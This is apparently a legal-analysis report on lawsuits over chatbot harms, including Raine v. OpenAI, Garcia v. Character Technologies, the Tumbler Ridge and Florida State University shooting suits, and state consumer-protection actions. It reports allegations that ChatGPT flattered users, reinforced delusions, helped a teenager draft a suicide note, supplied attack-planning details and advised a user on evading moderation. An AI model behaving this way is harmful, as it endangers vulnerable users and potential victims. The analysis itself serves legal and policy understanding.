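However, OpenAI released the flattering update on 25 April 2025, two weeks after the death of Adam Raine, whose parents brought the best-known of these cases. OpenAI's admission therefore does not apply to the version he used. Brooks had his conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so withdrawing it did not fix the problem.

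Florida makes the risk-benefit argument badly. It weighs the dangers against "any benefits of having an available AI chatbot", and jurors who use ChatGPT for recipes and homework are unlikely to conclude that nobody should have one. The better comparison is between ChatGPT and a less flattering version of it. One of Florida's proposed alternative designs is that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists, but that concerns how the company is managed rather than how the product is designed. Shamblin's parents are more concrete, saying that ChatGPT should have refused to discuss self-harm, ended such conversations and escalated the crisis for help. Those measures carry risks too, since ending the chat could leave a suicidal person alone at the worst moment.

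Failure to warn is a separate claim. California law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that they knew about or could have known about from the science of the time, as the legal publisher Nolo explains in *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Suicide?* (2025). ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes, which warns users about accuracy but not dependence. OpenAI conceded in August 2025, on the day that Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. A useful warning would have included this. His parents would have to show that OpenAI knew or could have known this before he died in April, and that a warning would have changed what he or they did.

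### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Both kinds of claim normally require a product, and the first important ruling on whether a chatbot is one came from Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he fell in love with the chatbot, which was based on a Game of Thrones character. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had licensed the developer's technology and rehired its key engineers.

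On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where the claims arise from ideas or expressions within it. She cited the lack of age checks and reporting tools as examples of defects. She let the negligence claims proceed without requiring Garcia to show that the company resembled a therapist, reasoning that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

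The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway let them invoke that right but said she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage. She left the question open, so a headline such as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling.

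Critics quickly attacked the ruling. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the reasoning on speech plainly wrong, since stringing words together is speech. Goldman, a law professor, also thinks that product liability should be limited to physical goods, and that an app's defects can't be separated from its ideas because nobody can describe the defects without discussing what the app does. The free-speech group FIRE complains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, that the ruling offered "only a cursory analysis."

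Goldman's point about the line is persuasive for some features and not others. An age check is easy to separate from anything the chatbot writes. Memory is fairly easy to separate too, because it selects which past details the model receives, and a company can switch it off without dictating any particular reply. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that such memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Flattery is harder to separate because it exists only in the chatbot's words. Plaintiffs can argue that the company made its design choice in training, when it decided what to reward, and that no employee ever meant to tell Setzer or Brooks anything. Even so, a judge who adopted Conway's test might dismiss the complaint about flattery and keep the one about age checks.

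Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court will resolve these questions in her case. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Judges in California may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August.

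They allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline. According to the complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, he mentioned suicide 213 times, and the software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the software rated the last image he sent at 0% for self-harm risk, according to Courthouse News.

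These figures, like Google's flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account, would carry more weight in a design claim than in a claim that the company had a duty to act. The parents can use them to show that a safer alternative existed, because the software could already recognise the danger and OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to end or redirect the conversation when it did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the parents, the company already blocks requests for copyrighted material this way. The zero score complicates their argument, because an automatic cut-off tied to that one image would not have been triggered, although the software had by then been flagging their son's messages for months.

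The parents also stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as their son did. That total may mix harmful replies with helpful ones, since a message urging him to call a crisis line probably mentions suicide too. The content of the replies is much worse for OpenAI than the count. The parents allege that ChatGPT told him it would not try to talk him out of his feelings, helped him draft a suicide note, and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning.

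The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence, along with a claim under California's unfair competition law. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, the negligence claims may survive. The defendants include ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" but said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had been having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid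 users to bypass its safeguards. That last argument may not persuade a jury, since a teenager who bypasses safeguards is among a chatbot's most foreseeable users.

Both sides' figures can be accurate. A chatbot's other messages can do harm even if it recommends a crisis line 100 times, and what it wrote could have caused the death of a boy who had been suicidal for years, so the jury would have to read the whole conversation.

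A trial looks some way off. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), that judge was still planning the litigation, which could last years, at a hearing on 24 July. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three more suits that it expects to join the same proceeding.

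### Profit as evidence

A plaintiff in a strict liability case does not have to explain why the manufacturer chose a dangerous design. The plaintiffs here still spend many pages of their complaints on the reason because a bad motive could lead to punitive damages, as it could in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

Most of the suits focus on the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, they claim that OpenAI released it early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also quotes an employee as saying that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

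The story is ugly if true, but the team whose testing OpenAI rushed assesses catastrophic risks, not flattery or emotional dependence. Several more weeks of those tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would treat a lonely teenager over seven months. The plaintiffs need evidence that somebody warned about flattery specifically, and they would look for it in OpenAI's internal messages.

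The engagement argument is that companies profit when users become attached to their chatbots. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the Raines allege that OpenAI knew "capturing users' emotional reliance meant market dominance", and they note that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion after GPT-4o came out. The increase is weak evidence, since investors were bidding up AI companies regardless of whether their chatbots flattered users.

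Brooks's case offers a more direct link. Florida says ChatGPT told him that he would need the paid version to develop his theory fully, and he subscribed at once. But each message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to OpenAI's costs, so long conversations do not automatically raise profits, though they supply training data and may keep people subscribed. OpenAI has also been expanding its advertising, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, and advertising would pay it more directly for the time people spend.

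A well-known American example of punitive damages involves the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, on evidence that its managers had known of cheap fixes and put them off to save money. The jury had awarded $125 million. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases are looking for documents that show similar decisions.

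In California, conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as the malice required for punitive damages. A company is generally liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong or approved it. This helps explain why so many complaints name Altman and describe decisions he allegedly made himself. Parents usually cannot win punitive damages for their own loss in a California wrongful death claim. To seek them, they must bring the claim their child could have brought, which is why the Raines sue on Adam's behalf as well as their own.

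In Florida, a defendant's financial motive can raise the cap on punitive damages. The cap is usually the greater of three times the compensation or $500,000. It rises to the greater of four times the compensation or $2 million if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and its decision-makers actually knew how dangerous the conduct was. Proving that financial gain was the only motive would be hard, and OpenAI would point to every safeguard it paid for. Still, the higher cap gives a plaintiff there a legal reason to prove that a company chose profit over safety.

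### The states' consumer protection suits

State attorneys general can also sue under consumer protection statutes, which forbid companies to mislead the public about what they sell. These claims depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman had "chosen profit over public safety", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

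Florida brings ten claims. The first four rest on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance. A practice is deceptive under the Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida's main example is OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state contrasts this with the deaths of young users and with studies in which researchers posing as teenagers obtained dangerous advice. It also says that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A company that knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive can owe up to $10,000 for each violation.

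Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as OpenAI's line that safety is core to its mission, as something every company says. The sentence about teenagers is more specific, though OpenAI can point to the word "helps" as a qualifier. Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements never mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but this argument is weak because the product itself carries a notice saying so.

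On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They say the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Arizona's attorney general, the only Democrat among the eight, comes closest to addressing what users tell chatbots. She alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

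The eight states' suits against OpenAI are modeled on New Mexico's case against Meta, in which a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties because the company had told the public its platforms were safe for children. A judge added $567 million in August, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether Meta's platforms had killed any particular child, and the eight states can likewise seek penalties without tracing each death to ChatGPT. They mainly need to show that OpenAI misled people about a danger it knew of.

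The states suing OpenAI want money and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It is hard to see how a misleading claim about teenagers' safety would justify that order.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. The average does little to answer these suits, which concern the small number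 of teenagers who talk to it for hours. OpenAI's newer safeguards may persuade a court that no further orders are necessary, but they don't change whether its earlier statements were true.

### Duty, defect and causation

Under the design theory, a plaintiff doesn't have to show a special relationship, the hardest step in the cases about silence, because a manufacturer's duty comes from selling the product. In California, that duty extends to bystanders injured by a defect as well as to buyers and users.

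A design claim makes a large difference to people who never used a chatbot. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. According to Florida's account, ChatGPT had told him that he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him. To bring a design claim, her estate does not need to show that OpenAI was anything like his therapist. In April 2026 a federal judge let another suit over the deaths go ahead alongside the state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, though he did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective. The Tumbler Ridge families can use the same theory if the chats show that GPT-4o encouraged the attacker, and it matters much less under this theory that she named no victim.

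The theory also weakens a defence that OpenAI uses in another suit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A design claim does not require that anyone at OpenAI knew about the gunman, only that some users would foreseeably ask about weapons while planning violence and that a safer chatbot would have answered differently. Section 230 is also less certain to protect OpenAI, because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

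The plaintiffs still have to prove a defect, and no jury has yet found one in a general-purpose chatbot. They also have to prove causation, which is probably harder. Courts have traditionally treated suicide and murder as independent acts that break the link to an earlier wrong, with exceptions where the earlier wrong made the act foreseeable. In California the defect must have been a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. The family has to connect the death to the feature they call defective, in the version of the model the person was using, so evidence that someone used ChatGPT heavily and then died is not enough.

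Chat logs make part of this easier to prove than in most product cases. An expert could feed the same messages to a version of the model trained to flatter less and show the jury what it would have written on the night the user died. But the user would probably have replied differently to that version, so after a few messages the real log no longer shows how the conversation would have gone. The expert also cannot show what the user would have done after the conversation ended, so the jury would have to rely on psychiatrists and on what his family knew of him.

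## The case against holding providers liable for what users do

Defenders of the providers argue that a provider should answer for its own wrongs, but not for a murder that one of its hundreds of millions of users decided to commit. Criminals have long used maps, telephones and libraries, and the law does not usually hold their suppliers liable for the crimes. OpenAI has made this argument in court over Tumbler Ridge and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

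### The rule about strangers

Under American common law, people who have not created a danger generally have no duty to protect others from it. The California Supreme Court set out the state's current version of this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), in an opinion by Justice Kruger. Three young athletes had sued USA Taekwondo, which governed the sport, and the US Olympic Committee, which oversaw USA Taekwondo, over sexual abuse by their coach. An appeals court let the claim against USA Taekwondo proceed because that organization could bar the coach from the sport, but dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had no direct control over him. The California Supreme Court upheld that dismissal.

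Under Kruger's test, a judge first asks whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or whether "some other set of circumstances" created a duty to protect. If so, the judge weighs policy factors, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy the burden would be, to decide whether to limit the duty. The law firm Severson points out that judges cannot use those factors to create a duty where the first step finds none. Plaintiffs therefore cannot win just by showing that calling the police is easy and that a school shooting is a grave harm.

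OpenAI can close a user's account, much as USA Taekwondo could bar a coach. But barring a coach from the sport removes him from the place where he meets his victims, while a user banned from ChatGPT can still go anywhere else. The plaintiffs' better argument is that the general rule covers only people who did not create the danger. If ChatGPT encouraged an attacker or helped with the plan, OpenAI is no longer a bystander, and a court may not need to find a special relationship.

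*Dyroff*, a federal appeal decided two years before *Brown*, is closer to the chatbot cases. Wesley Greer used Experience Project, a website where people discussed their lives anonymously, to find heroin. He bought some from another user and died because it contained fentanyl (Justia, *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group*, 2019). His mother argued that the site had steered him to drug discussions and emailed him when someone replied.

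The appeals court held that the site's owner owed Greer no duty of care because the site's recommendations and emails worked the same way whatever the subject, so they had not made him worse off. The owner's lawyers, in Lewis Brisbois' *California Team Secures Dismissal of Wrongful Death Suit Against Social Networking Website*, say the principle covers sites that carry users' communications in a "content-neutral fashion". Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, reads the decision as an emphatic rejection of any general duty of care for online services.

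If a website owes no duty to a user who dies, it is hard to see why it would owe one to a stranger whom a user attacks. The federal court hearing the Tumbler Ridge suits also normally has to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law, unless later California decisions point the other way. But ChatGPT is not neutral about content, because it composes a different reply to each message and OpenAI's classifiers sort conversations by what they contain. *Dyroff* therefore helps OpenAI more against a complaint that it let someone use the service than against a complaint about a reply.

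### Aiding and abetting

The Tumbler Ridge families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack. Against this claim, the defence can cite the US Supreme Court's unanimous decision in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). In that case, relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew that the group recruited on their platforms, but failed to remove it and recommended its posts to users.

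Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the court, rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had given the group only what they gave everyone else. He compared them to phone companies, which do not become accomplices when criminals make calls. The relatives' real complaint was that the companies had failed to stop the group, and the law rarely treats a failure to act as help unless there was a separate duty to act.

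*Taamneh* interpreted a federal anti-terrorism statute, so it does not control claims under state law. But Thomas relied on common-law principles, and California's similar test requires that the defendant actually know of the specific wrong and give substantial assistance or encouragement.

The survivors who sued in September allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia repeats the families' allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled their own staff (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If true, that is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the plan, but staying silent does not amount to assisting the attack.

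The plaintiffs can point to what ChatGPT wrote as assistance, but they need to show that OpenAI helped Van Rootselaar at a time when it knew about her violent chats. The people who knew about those chats closed her account in June 2025. Any later help came from software, through a second account that OpenAI says it had not discovered. The plaintiffs could argue that whatever a user tells the model counts as the company's knowledge, but no settled rule supports that.

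### OpenAI's motion in the Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI's motion to dismiss these suits rests mainly on duty. The text became public in December, and Bot Mutiny summarised it from a TechCrunch report. OpenAI contrasts itself with a psychotherapist "whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", wording that resembles California's statute on therapists. OpenAI is arguing both that it is not a therapist and that Van Rootselaar had not identified a victim.

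OpenAI also defends what ChatGPT wrote. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The families allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content, but OpenAI says those updates frustrated her. By its account, she received a run of "safe completions", replies that stay within safety limits without flatly refusing, and then wrote that she disliked the new versions and would use another company's model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

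If that is right, the safeguards drove her away, and some of her planning may have happened elsewhere. But the refusals also help the plaintiffs, because a system that refuses one person 1,800 times has detected something concerning about her. The total also doesn't show how many violent requests ChatGPT granted. According to TechCrunch, Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation systems, and a jury could give one such reply more weight than many refusals.

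These figures should matter little on a motion to dismiss, which judges decide on the plaintiffs' version of the facts. OpenAI can still point to the complete chat logs, because British Columbia attached them to its complaint and judges may consider documents that a plaintiff attaches. But the Ninth Circuit has warned judges against using such documents to settle disputed facts at this stage.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the quoted conversations entirely secret and ordered the records released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Lawyers may still black out weapons instructions and references to third parties, and the two sides have not resolved what happens to the complete logs. The judge has not ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone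 a duty.

She may never have to, because in September OpenAI separately asked her to dismiss the cases so that the plaintiffs would have to sue in Canada. The doctrine of *forum non conveniens* allows a US judge to dismiss a case when a foreign court is available and much better placed to hear it. OpenAI argues that the victims, police, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating local companies.

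The doctrine is fairly favourable to defendants when the plaintiffs are foreign. In Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed the dismissal of a suit over a plane crash in Scotland that killed Scottish passengers, although Scottish law was less advantageous to their families. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI's staff, not anyone in British Columbia, made the central decision not to call the police. It is also awkward for OpenAI to rely on the province's interests when the province chose to sue in California.

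OpenAI would lose possible defenses by moving to Canadian courts, because Canada has no First Amendment and no statute like Section 230. Those courts may also be more open to a duty to warn. But Canadian awards are usually much smaller, especially for the death of a child, and that difference may matter more to the company.

### The Florida State University shooting

Just before lunchtime on 17 April 2025, a gunman walked in and out of buildings on Florida State University's campus in Tallahassee, firing a handgun. He killed Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old catering executive and father of two, and Robert Morales, 57, who coordinated the university's dining services. Accounts differ on whether five or six other people were hurt. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student who is now 21, and intend to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty.

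Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports her allegation that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave him information on the time and place that would maximise the number of victims, and on the gun and ammunition to use. They say its answers also included a statement that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved.

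Three survivors then sued. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), both filed on 14 July, blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic assistance". In August a third survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT "provided factual responses to questions" using information widely available online, and did not encourage anything illegal. This defense is persuasive about the student union's busy hours, which any student could learn by walking past. If Ikner had already made clear what he was considering, it is less persuasive about the gun and much less so about the remark on children, because the same fact can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the person asking has just disclosed.

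In court, OpenAI denies that it could have known of the plan or had to warn anyone, according to Law360. Nothing public indicates that anyone at the company read Ikner's chats beforehand, so the defence is stronger on this point than in Tumbler Ridge. Joshi anticipates this argument in her complaint, saying OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. She attributes the company's lack of knowledge to how it chose to build the product.

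Florida's law on duty may help her. Its Supreme Court held in McCain v. Florida Power (1992) that people whose activity creates a foreseeable risk generally have to take care to reduce it. Judge Conway reasoned similarly in Garcia, the Character.AI case. OpenAI would say the risk came from Ikner, and that Florida, like California, usually requires a special relationship before anyone has to control another person. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

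Florida is also investigating OpenAI for possible crimes, which is rare for a technology company in such a case. In April 2026 state prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies since March 2024 on threats and on reporting crimes, along with lists of executives and ChatGPT staff. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges.

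But ChatGPT is not a person, and Florida's rule requires a conscious intent that the crime take place. A corporation's criminal intent ordinarily comes from its employees. Prosecutors would need to show that an employee wanted the shooting to happen, and nobody has suggested that one did. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more plausible charge, since it requires reckless disregard for life but not intent to kill. Uthmeier conceded that prosecuting over a language model's conduct is "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

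The investigation was still open on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would push for new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). That suggests he doubts existing law is enough. No charges against OpenAI appear to have followed.

### When a person chooses to kill

A careless company can escape liability if somebody else's deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm, which lawyers call a superseding cause. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken front door after a string of burglaries cannot escape liability by blaming the next burglar, since keeping burglars out is the reason to fix the door.

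The exception weakens OpenAI's defence in the cases over its not reporting users. A duty to report a threat of murder exists because the person might commit murder, so a court that finds such a duty can hardly call the murder unforeseeable. OpenAI would do better to argue that a report would have changed nothing. It hints at this argument in its motion on Canada, where it says the suits would overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices". Before a jury, its lawyers would probably ask what the police, doctors and school already knew about Van Rootselaar and what they had done about it.

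In the Florida cases, the plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference. If Ikner is guilty, he might have attacked the same building at the same hour without any help. Joshi could try to show that ChatGPT's answer led Ikner to choose the hour when her husband was there, and she does not have to prove that there would have been no shooting without it. The time of the question and anything Ikner wrote next could be strong evidence, but he may never testify about what he would have done without the answer.

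Courts are slower to hold a company responsible for a deliberate killing than for harm its audience causes through carelessness. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. A family suing a provider could argue that a chatbot praising a violent plan also makes violence more likely, but the listeners in *Weirum* were careless, while a user who carries out a violent plan acts deliberately.

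How much a negligent provider owes for a user's violence can depend on the state. In Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), which arose from a shooting in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a jury should not divide the fault between a negligent business and a deliberate attacker. A negligent provider there could owe the full compensation, while an attacker with no money pays nothing. California usually lets jurors assign the attacker a share of the fault, which reduces what the company owes for pain and grief but not necessarily for medical bills and lost income. The complaint that providers pay for their users' crimes is therefore more justified in Florida than in California.

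### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company from liability for content the company helped create.

Section 230 is a weak defence for ChatGPT's own replies because the model, not the user, writes them. A provider can argue that the model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data, or that a reply is a neutral tool's response to a prompt. These arguments might work for a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word. They are much harder to make for a suicide note or a clinical report on a former girlfriend that did not exist until ChatGPT wrote it. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, has said that it does not cover generative AI.

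The Section 230 defence is stronger against a claim that the provider failed to police what the user wrote, because the user's messages come from someone other than the provider. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit explained that Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty would require a service to monitor other people's content. A plaintiff who says that OpenAI should have scanned Ikner's messages for signs of violence comes close to asking for such monitoring. In *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the website and also found no duty of care.

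The plaintiffs' best reply is Doe v. Internet Brands (2016). Two men used a networking site for models to lure women to fake auditions, where they drugged and raped them. One victim alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men but warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the owner could have posted a warning without removing or monitoring user content. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn.

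The same court later applied that reasoning where a defendant has "actual knowledge of a specific harm", according to Fenwick's *The Ninth Circuit Limits Immunity from Negligent Failure to Warn Cases*. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use it, since they say that OpenAI's staff had already read the chats and needed only to make a phone call. Joshi has a weaker case if nobody had read Ikner's chats. She would do better to focus on ChatGPT's replies, where Section 230 gives OpenAI the least protection.

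### The free speech defence

Providers also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, or at least a user's right to read it. In Garcia, Character Technologies compared its app to Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons and Dragons, which families had blamed for suicides in earlier lawsuits, according to Courthouse News. Courts rejected those older claims, partly because songwriters would write much less freely if they were liable for what their most vulnerable listeners did. The company also compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 are protected by the First Amendment.

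Conway declined to dismiss the case on this ground, but other judges may disagree with her. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her doubts with a Georgia defamation case from the same month, Walters v. OpenAI, in which the judge appeared to treat ChatGPT's output as speech. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a reposted critique of the Garcia ruling, raises the example of Florida banning ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor. Surely the state could not do that, so chatbot output must have some constitutional protection.

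But protected speech can still lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its instructions. The First Amendment did not bar the suit, because the publisher had conceded for purposes of the motion that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. *Weirum* is even better for plaintiffs, since the radio station had not intended any harm. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it.

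OpenAI can distinguish both cases. It did not set out to help murderers, and telling someone when a building is busy is not like selling a guide to killing. Under Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the government can punish speech that advocates violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Answering a factual question would almost never meet that test. The plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT was answering one person about his own plan rather than addressing the public, which looks more like an accomplice's advice than a book or a song.

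Joshi argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to children, after the judge allowed claims about design features that did not depend on what other users posted. That distinction between design and content is less useful against a chatbot, because what Joshi calls conduct is largely text.

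The First Amendment helps OpenAI much less against the claim that it should have called the police about Van Rootselaar, because the families can make that claim without objecting to anything ChatGPT wrote.

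## The case for keeping chats confidential

A provider could avoid suits like those over Tumbler Ridge by calling the police whenever a chat looked dangerous. People who put confidentiality first think this would harm users who were only joking or venting, as well as those who would then keep their worst thoughts to themselves.

### How far a duty to report could spread

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh wrote *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* for The Volokh Conspiracy in response to an article that would apply the Tarasoff duty to AI therapy apps. He considers where such a duty would stop. He is sceptical of Tarasoff itself but concedes that the article's argument is plausible, since state judges created the duty and could extend it to software.

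Volokh is more concerned about an older and broader rule, that anyone who supplies something that may help another person do harm has to take reasonable care. This rule is why Doe can sue OpenAI for negligent entrustment. A carmaker likewise supplies the car that a drunk driver crashes, so Volokh asks whether the maker of a car that can detect erratic driving would have to make it report the driver to the police. He also asks whether Google or Alexa would have to report questions that look like preparation for a crime. He does not predict that courts will go this far, but he thinks legislatures or judges may have to step in, because negligence law could otherwise push manufacturers into watching their customers.

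This worry applies more to some chatbot suits than to others. A duty limited to threats that employees have read, as in Tumbler Ridge, would not affect a carmaker whose staff never see the car's data. But Joshi, the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting, argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to raise the alarm by itself, which would make it very close to Volokh's car.

After Tumbler Ridge, some experts wanted to extend Canada's Online Harms Act, a bill that had lapsed in 2025, to chatbots. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects in michaelgeist.ca's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate*. The bill covered social media, where one post can reach a huge audience. A message to ChatGPT has no audience, and Geist finds it hard to distinguish from a search query, a text or an email. The bill also exempted private messages and,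 apart from material on child sexual abuse, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The justice department cited both limits when it argued that the bill complied with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A 2021 proposal for monitoring and rapid reports to the police had drawn heavy criticism, partly because it would have encouraged companies to report too much.

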